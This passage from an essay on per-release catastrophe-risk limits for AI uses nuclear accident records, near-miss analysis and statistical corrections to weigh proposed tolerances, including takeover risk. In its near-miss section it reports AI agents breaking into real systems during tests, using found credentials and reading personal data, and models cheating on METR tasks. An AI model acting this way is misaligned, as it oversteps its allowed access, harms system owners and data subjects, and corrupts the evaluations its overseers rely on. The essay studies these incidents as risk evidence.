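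Nuclear power has a much longer record. A 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, 2012) counted about 14,500 reactor-years of civil operation worldwide. In that time, one reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

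| What to count | Observed rate per reactor-year | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three accidents | 1 in 4,800 | 4 times as high |
| Five melted cores | 1 in 2,900 | 7 times as high |

Which row applies depends on whether the three Fukushima reactors, all disabled by one tsunami, count as one event or three. Three accidents could also be bad luck. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. At 1 in 100,000, a common target for newer plants, it would have been about 1 in 2,200.

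In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, Raju (2016) compared the accident record with the industry's own risk calculations and concluded that the record was enough to reject the calculations with high confidence. He argued that this holds for any reasonable assumption about how safety standards vary between regions and over time. The 1975 figure described American plants, which differ greatly from Chernobyl, so its defenders can question whether that accident counts against it, but the reactors at Fukushima were of an American design.

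A single accident can change such estimates a great deal. Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, estimated the risk of a meltdown somewhere in the world in the coming year, using a method that gives more weight to recent years and does not treat accidents as independent. Fukushima raised their estimate tenfold.

Both examples are famous because of their accidents, so they are not a fair sample of official risk estimates. But they show that competent organisations can understate a risk by a factor of four to a thousand, and that a short safe record is unlikely to reveal the error.

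### What near misses add

Engineers who have few disasters to count can study smaller events that could have led to one. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that does this for reactors. When a pump fails or a power line goes down, its analysts work out which safety systems were still available and how likely the core was to suffer damage from that point. They call the event a precursor if the probability was at least one in a million. The overall risk is then roughly

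expected catastrophes = number of precursors × average chance that one becomes a catastrophe

Several incidents involving AI systems in 2026 may have been warning signs. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had left them connected by mistake. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each session, according to IBTimes UK. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI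 Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during its own tests, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of company and government systems in 2026.

The rate of such events per opportunity is harder to estimate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of its four cases. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but most of those sessions gave the model no route to an outside system. The useful figure would be how often the model took such a route when it had one, which can't be calculated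 from Anthropic's transcript count.

The fourth case happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When METR described the model's weeks of public use as free of major incidents, the break-in had already happened, but Anthropic did not know about it. METR's statement was still correct because the incident took place in testing, but a reviewer who had known about it might well have been less confident.

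The second factor in the formula, the chance that such an event becomes a catastrophe, is a guess. If that chance was 1 in 1,000 for each of the four cases, the expected number of catastrophes was 0.004, and if it was 1 in 100,000, the expected number was 0.00004. Nuclear analysts can calculate this chance because they know which safety systems stand between a failed pump and a melted core, but nobody has mapped the comparable safeguards for an AI agent inside someone else's network.

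Near misses can still change an observer's estimate of the risk. Suppose that in the two-state example an observer would expect four near misses a year in the dangerous state and two in the safe one. Seeing four in a year would roughly double the odds of the dangerous state, raising its probability from 10% to 19%. It would take 77 safe releases to bring the probability back to 10%. If near misses were equally common in both states, seeing four would not change the probability.

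People disagree about whether a near miss is evidence of danger, because an accident almost happened, or of safety, because something prevented it. Feynman found that NASA officials had wrongly treated near misses as evidence of safety before the Challenger accident, in which a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. Hot gas had eroded these seals on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, and that the erosion was a warning that nobody understood the system.

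In a similar dispute, Anthropic has changed its account of its own incidents. According to Zvi, the company told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, then later retreated from that position. In its August statement, Anthropic blamed poor operational security but also two faults in the models that it had described in earlier system cards: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The cause matters for the total risk because the company can correct a misconfigured test once, while a fault in how it trains models may recur in every later release.

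Precursors of one kind of catastrophe are also weak evidence about another. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of the Harvard study that the Gazette article describes, expects a large AI-enabled attack eventually. He says recent months have shown that the best models are extremely good at hacking, but he is less certain about biological and chemical terrorism, where there is less open research and no major incident so far.

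In its review, METR advised Anthropic to track how often precursor behaviours occur in its own use of models and how this changes over time. METR's own tests give an idea of what such data might look like. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 5 runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did. It cautioned that it had used different software and checks for the two models, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

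## From a ceiling on the total to a limit on each release

A record of safe releases cannot show that the risk per release is small enough, but a ceiling on the total determines how small it has to be. Suppose that a regulator will accept a cumulative risk of at most *C* over *N* releases, and that every release has the same conditional probability *p*. The per-release limit then follows from the ceiling just as an annual risk follows from a total over many years, with releases in place of years:

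*p* ≤ 1 − (1 − *C*)^(1/*N*)

To keep the total risk over the running example's 300 releases to 1%, the survival probability must be at least 99%. The 300th root of 99% is 0.9999665, so each release may carry a risk of at most 0.00335%, or about 1 in 30,000. The simpler rule *C*/*N*, which divides the ceiling equally, gives 0.00333%.

| Ceiling over 300 releases | Exact per-release limit | *C*/*N* |
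|---|---|---|
| 25.9% | 10 in 10,000 | 8.6 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 3.51 in 10,000 | 3.33 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 3.35 in 100,000 | 3.33 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.33 in a million | 3.33 in a million |

The example's 0.1% per release is about thirty times too high for a ceiling of 1%.

### The same rules in statistics

Statisticians use both formulas when they run many tests at once. Suppose a company tests twenty useless drugs, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one appears to work is 64%. To keep that chance to no more than 5%, the company can test each drug at 5% ÷ 20 = 0.25%, which is called the Bonferroni correction. The exact formula, called the Šidák correction, gives 0.256%.

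Bonferroni's rule follows from the union bound, so it holds however the tests or releases depend on one another. Šidák's rule requires independence unless each *p* is a conditional probability. In the boxes case, where only one box can contain the bomb, the total risk is exactly the sum of the individual risks. With a 1% ceiling, 300 releases at Šidák's limit would carry a total risk of 1.005%, which hardly matters. With a 50% ceiling, they would carry 69%. A regulator who limits each release to *C*/*N* stays within the ceiling in every case, and this limit is barely stricter than Šidák's when the ceiling is low.

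The releases don't all need the same limit, because only the sum of their risks matters. If 290 of the 300 are minor updates that each carry a one-in-a-million risk, together they use up 0.029 percentage points of a 1% ceiling. The remaining ten could carry almost 0.1% each. This applies Ord's idea of a risk budget to releases instead of generations.

The developer then has to divide each release's limit among the kinds of catastrophe the model could cause. A limit of 1 in 30,000, split equally among four kinds, allows 1 in 120,000 for each. The ceiling also has to cover every developer. If six companies each held its releases to a 1% ceiling, the total risk could reach 5.9%. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo on a meeting of experts in Oxford, point out that researchers mostly study how each company manages its own risk, although society bears the risk from all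 of them together.

### How far dependence can loosen the limit

In the hidden-fact case, where one shared cause accounts for all the danger, each release could have a risk equal to the whole 1% ceiling instead of 0.0033%. Dependence between releases can therefore raise the limit on each one by a factor of up to *N*, here 300.

A regulator can rarely count on more than a fraction of that. In the earlier example, there is a 10% chance that current safety methods fail on every model, and no danger otherwise. The table compares the highest average risk per release under that shared uncertainty with the limit for independent releases.

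| Ceiling over 300 releases | Limit if releases are independent | Limit if they share the 10% unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0034% | 0.0035% |
| 5% | 0.017% | 0.023% |
| 9% | 0.031% | 0.077% |
| 10% | 0.035% | 10% |

At a 10% ceiling, the shared unknown removes the limit on each release, because the total is only 10% even if catastrophe is certain in the bad case. At a 1% ceiling, it makes almost no difference. The total stays under 1% only if the chance of a catastrophe in the bad case is below one in ten, and when risks are that small, the combined risk is close to the sum of the individual risks. A shared unknown loosens the limit substantially only when the probability of the bad case is close to the ceiling, and a developer who asked for a looser limit on these grounds would have to show that the bad case is that unlikely.

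### When the number of releases is wrong

A regulator has to choose the limit before anyone knows how many releases there will be. Thirty releases a year add up to 300 over ten years, but to about 780 if the number grows by 20% a year. If the regulator sets a limit of 3.35 in 100,000 to keep the total risk to 1% over 300 releases, the cumulative risk over 780 releases will be about 2.6%, even if every developer keeps to the limit. Keeping the total to 1% would have required a limit of about 1.3 in 100,000.

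| Releases over ten years | Total risk at the limit set for 300 | Limit needed for a 1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.5% | 6.7 in 100,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.4 in 100,000 |
| 780 | 2.6% | 1.3 in 100,000 |
| 1,100 | 3.6% | 0.9 in 100,000 |

Overestimating the number of releases makes the limit on each one stricter than it has to be, while underestimating it lets the total risk exceed the ceiling. People will discover an underestimate later, because a developer will complain at once about a limit that is too strict, but nobody has a direct interest in noticing, in the seventh year, that the industry has already made its 300th release.

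Regulators can avoid forecasting ten years ahead by first dividing the ceiling among the years. A 1% ceiling over ten years allows about 0.1% a year, and regulators then need to know only how many releases developers plan for the coming year. If the number of releases grows 20% a year, the limit for each release would fall from 3.4 in 100,000 in the first year to 0.65 in 100,000 in the tenth, when there would be about 155 releases. The total risk over the ten years would stay at 1%. The limit would tighten even if models became no more dangerous, because the same yearly allowance would be divided among more releases.

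A regulator who calculated the limit on each release by assuming thirty substantial models a year, but then applied it separately to every minor version, would allow several times the intended total risk.

### Ceilings per year and for a whole period

The same percentage ceiling leads to very different limits on each release depending on the period it covers. The table uses a ceiling of 1% and thirty releases a year.

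| The 1% covers | Limit per release | Total allowed over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each month | 0.40% | 70% |
| Each year | 0.034% | 9.6% |
| Ten years | 0.0034% | 1% |
| Eighty years | 0.0004% | 0.13% |

An annual ceiling is easier to administer, because each year's releases face a fixed allowance that officials can change as they learn more. But the allowance renews every year, so it doesn't limit the total risk over time. A regulator who keeps renewing a 1% annual ceiling has accepted, perhaps without deciding to, a total risk of about 55% over an 80-year lifetime.

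A ceiling for the whole period limits the total risk but doesn't specify how developers should spread it over time. They might use up a ten-year allowance of 1% in the first year, with thirty releases at 0.034% each, and the ceiling would then forbid any release for the next nine years. They would probably ask the regulator for a new allowance instead. A ten-year ceiling also covers only ten particular years, so if a regulator grants a fresh 1% every decade, the total risk over eighty years is 7.7%.

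### Numerical tolerances proposed for AI

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend stating risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, per unit of time. Where severity is hard to measure, they suggest setting a probability for a described scenario instead. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If this limit covers all models together, each of thirty releases a year can carry a risk of at most about 0.35%. If it applied to each model separately, thirty models at the limit would have a 96% chance of leading to at least one such event in a year. The first reading fits the framework's definition of risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems.

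The framework's other example, a 1% annual chance of $500 million in economic damage, gives a limit of 0.034% per release. Both events are much smaller than the catastrophes in the running example, and Campos and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate a format. They think regulators should set the real ones through a democratic process. Until then, they argue, developers will still be setting a tolerance through their choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell what it is. Caputo and colleagues also call the choice of level a political question that governments have so far left to the companies, and mention surveys of the people affected as one way to start answering it.

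The companies' policies contain no figure to convert, and all twelve scored poorly on risk tolerance in the 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues. The rest of their risk analysis was also weak. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas graded. Stelling and colleagues also argue that a stated tolerance makes it visible when a company weakens its standards. A company that raised a published ceiling from 1% to 3% would have to say so, while one that promises to avoid "unacceptable" risk can loosen its standard without changing the wording of its policy.

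A much higher number comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 for slowing AI development. One option is for the US government to require each frontier company to incur less than 1% existential risk per month, as judged by independent assessors with access to the company. The forecasters derive this limit from an example in which moving at full speed from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything takes eighteen months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They think regulation could cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, and they divide the 40% among three companies.

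Spreading a 40% risk over three companies and eighteen months gives 0.95% per company per month, close to the AI Futures Project's 1% threshold. But the project also expects regulation to slow the transition. If the transition took thirty months, using up the year or so that the project thinks the United States could wait, the average would have to be below 0.6%. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together carry a risk of about 30% a year. If all of that risk came from thirty releases, the limit would be 1.2% each, twelve times the figure in the running example. The AI Futures Project calls its threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the FAA's one in a billion per flight-hour. It chose 1% as the lowest threshold that it thinks the United States could achieve by acting alone.

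Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, starts from what people would accept. According to PC Gamer, he testified that a reasonable risk of human extinction would be "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, quotes him giving a range from one in 100 million to one in a billion. Russell's argument there is that if people accept a one in ten million annual chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be much smaller. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports that he used one in a million for meltdowns, but the same limit of one in 100 million for extinction.

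Thirty releases a year would have to share that one in 100 million, which leaves each with about one in 3 billion.

| Event | Proposed tolerance | Limit per release at thirty a year |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible AI takeover | 1% per month for each of three companies | 1.2% |
| Damage to critical infrastructure | 10% a year | 0.35% |
| $500 million of economic damage | 1% a year | 0.034% |
| Human extinction | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 3 billion |

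The limits in the first and last rows differ by a factor of about 36 million, although they concern events of similar severity. Russell based his limit on what people ought to demand of a technology they could choose not to build, while the AI Futures Project assumed that somebody will build it soon.

Russell's estimates of how far AI exceeds his limit also need care. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes a factor of 10 to 50 million, and Koch a factor of 10 million. Dividing 10% by one in 100 million gives 10 million, but the limit is for one year, while the 10% is some executives' estimate for the whole future or an unstated period. A 10% risk spread over a century is 0.105% a year, about 100,000 times the limit, and a 25% risk spread over thirty years is almost a million times the limit. Russell told Whitworth that AI systems were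 "100,000 to a million times too dangerous", which fits this conversion. His argument does not depend on which factor is right, because even the smallest is enormous.

Ord estimates the natural existential risk at one in ten thousand per century, or about one in a million per year, which is a hundred times Russell's limit. A critic might therefore call the limit too strict, but people commonly demand more safety from risks that others impose on them than from natural ones such as asteroids and volcanoes, which nobody chose. Meeting Russell's limit would make AI a negligible part of the total danger, which is a stricter standard than keeping the total tolerable.

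### Deriving a ceiling from what the risk buys

Analogies with nuclear power and guesses about what is achievable both leave out the benefits of AI. The economist Charles Jones weighs these benefits against the danger in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). He asks how many years of a constant annual risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster economic growth.

Suppose, in a simplified version of this problem, that consumption grows by 10% a year while society uses advanced AI, and that each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. When society stops using it, the growth and the risk both end, and consumption stays at the level it has reached. Suppose also that, at today's living standards, people would accept a 1% risk of extinction only for a permanent rise in consumption of at least 6%. At the start, then, a year of AI use is worth the risk, because it raises consumption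 by 10%.

As people get richer, the price rises. They have more to lose, and an extra 10% of consumption adds less to their lives. Society should stop when the price of a 1% risk reaches 10%. If *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing that people get from consumption *c*, this happens when

*u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = growth rate ÷ annual risk = 10

The left side is the price, and *c* × *u*′(*c*) is the gain in wellbeing from a proportional rise in consumption. How quickly the price rises with consumption depends on risk aversion, which here measures how fast the value of extra consumption declines. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, while at 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If today's consumption counts as 1, the price is 6 + ln *c* at a risk aversion of 1 and 7*c* − 1 at a risk aversion of 2.

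The table shows the equation's solutions for four values of risk aversion used in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI, growth and existential risk. The paper's range of 0.7 to 2 covers the reasonable estimates from earlier research.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Cumulative risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No end | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |
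| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 times today's | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |

People with a risk aversion of 1 would accept a one in three chance of extinction for lives of enormous wealth, but those with a risk aversion of 2 would stop after less than five years. At 0.7, each doubling of consumption adds more wellbeing than the last, so people become more willing to accept the risk as they get richer and never have a reason to stop. The sharp change around 1 occurs because, above 1, even limitless consumption adds only a finite amount of wellbeing, a point the study takes partly from Jones.

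The equation also implies that society should use AI in a given year only if that year's risk is below the growth rate divided by the price. At the start, this ceiling is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. With thirty releases that year, the limit would be 0.056% each. If AI raised growth by only 3% a year, the ceiling would be 0.5% a year and the limit 0.017%. With a risk aversion of 2, a society that had doubled its consumption would have a price of 13, so even at 10% growth its limit per release would fall to about 0.026%. A ceiling based on costs and benefits therefore changes over time, and a richer society should generally demand safer models.

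Several assumptions make these ceilings too high. The calculation assumes that an economy without AI would not grow, although economies grew before AI. It also assumes that society can end the risk at any time, which would be impossible for models whose weights are public. The price of 6 reflects what people would accept for themselves, so it gives little weight to the future generations who matter most in Ord's argument.

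Leaving out people's concern for their descendants works in the opposite direction. Suppose AI cut everyone's ordinary annual risk of death from 1% to 0.5% but added a 0.5% annual risk of extinction. Each person would be about as likely as before to die in a given year. Someone who cared only about her own survival would be indifferent, but a parent who wanted her children to have descendants would not. The choice of formula is also uncertain. Economists developed these wellbeing functions for decisions about saving and investment, and *The Economics of p(doom)* urges caution because few other studies have applied them to human extinction.

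### Whether anyone can check such a limit

A developer that had to keep the risk of each release below 1 in 30,000 could not show from its track record that it had done so, since that would take about 90,000 safe releases. It would have to rely on a very good argument instead. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, the risk in the flawed case has to be below about 0.34% to stay within the limit. To meet Russell's limit, that risk would have to be below 1 in 30 million.

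The AI Futures Project accepts much of this objection to its proposal. It calls risk assessment subjective, notes that METR's published assessment of AI companies contains no quantitative estimates, and expects companies to put pressure on the assessors. A government could also punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that an assessor's estimate was biased. Averaging several assessors' estimates, as the proposal suggests, would reduce any one assessor's influence but would not correct a mistake they all made.

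One reply is to use the limit, which no experiment could test directly, to set thresholds for things that developers can test. In the invented biological example, the 0.1% came from multiplying three chances, and a developer can test one of them, the 10% chance that the model supplies the missing step. To bring the product down to 1 in 30,000, that chance has to fall from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 300, so the model's safeguards have to stop 29 out of every 30 cases in which it would otherwise have helped. By the rule of three, about 900 realistic trials without a success would support the 1 in 300 figure, and a developer could run that many.

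Campos and colleagues build their framework around this step. For example, experts would judge which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company by ten percentage points. Those tasks become a test, and the model's score, together with the risk tolerance, determines how well the safeguards have to work. A developer that cannot meet that standard has to halt development. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist against the most severe risks, so in practice a developer often has to limit the model's capabilities instead.

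Even with the test, the other two probabilities in the example are still guesses. If both should have been twice as high, the safeguards would have to be four times as effective. Attackers can also try more than once. If a model gave way once in 300 single attempts, a group that tried 300 times would have a 63% chance of getting through. Each trial therefore has to imitate a whole campaign by a determined group, and 900 such trials would be expensive. Caputo and colleagues think numerical methods suit cybersecurity best. Victims already report many attacks, and small incidents should appear before large ones, so analysts can check their estimates against them. For risks with "unacceptably large error bars", they recommend classifying models by how far each model could take a described scenario, without assigning a probability.

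Another reply is to make fewer releases, since a smaller *N* allows a higher limit on each. If each release carries a 0.1% risk, a 1% ceiling allows ten releases in a decade, or one a year for the whole world. Ten releases are far too few to verify that figure, because showing that *p* is below 0.1% would take 3,000 safe releases. Fewer releases may also not reduce the danger. Gan separates the hazard of having a model of a given capability in use, which builds up month by month, from the hazard of advancing to a more capable one, which depends on how far capability rises and not on how fast. Replacing ten small advances with one large one leaves the second hazard unchanged, and merely waiting between advances adds months of the first. Cutting releases lowers the total risk only if the models become less capable than they would have been, or if developers use the extra time to make them safer.

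Developers could also have to produce stronger evidence before each release. Koch reports that Russell wants developers to demonstrate that the risk of losing control is below a defined limit. If that limit were one in 3 billion, no present method could show that a model that might plausibly cause extinction meets it, so the limit would in effect ban such models until developers found a different way to build AI. Russell would probably see that as the limit's purpose.

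Gan calculates the value of better evidence under less extreme ceilings. In Gan's scenario, the regulator promises to keep the hazard below about 1.6% per company per month and to delay development by no more than a year. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. If the regulator cannot rule out lower productivity, no rule can guarantee both.

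Gan also describes a plan that would work at 69%. Companies would put all their computing power into safety research for a year, then follow their normal development path using a small share of what would by then be a much larger supply of computing power. The plan would leave an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and would cost customers 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of research would be enough and the cost would fall to 4.1%. Knowing how productive safety research is would therefore save customers about a tenth of the value of the industry's services in this scenario.

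A monthly limit on the hazard does not by itself limit the total risk. If the three companies in Gan's scenario stayed exactly at the ceiling for the thirty months that development may take, the cumulative risk would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The cumulative risk under the plan above is much lower because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

Some of the AI Futures Project's other proposals avoid estimating risk. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Another would let them use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research. Auditors could check rules like these much more easily than a probability. But Gan points out that they fix the pace of development and leave the risk uncertain, whereas a ceiling does the reverse. If safety research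 turned out to be half as productive as expected, a company under the computing rule would finish its most capable model on the same date, with a far higher chance of catastrophe. Under an enforced ceiling, it would have to finish the model later or not at all.
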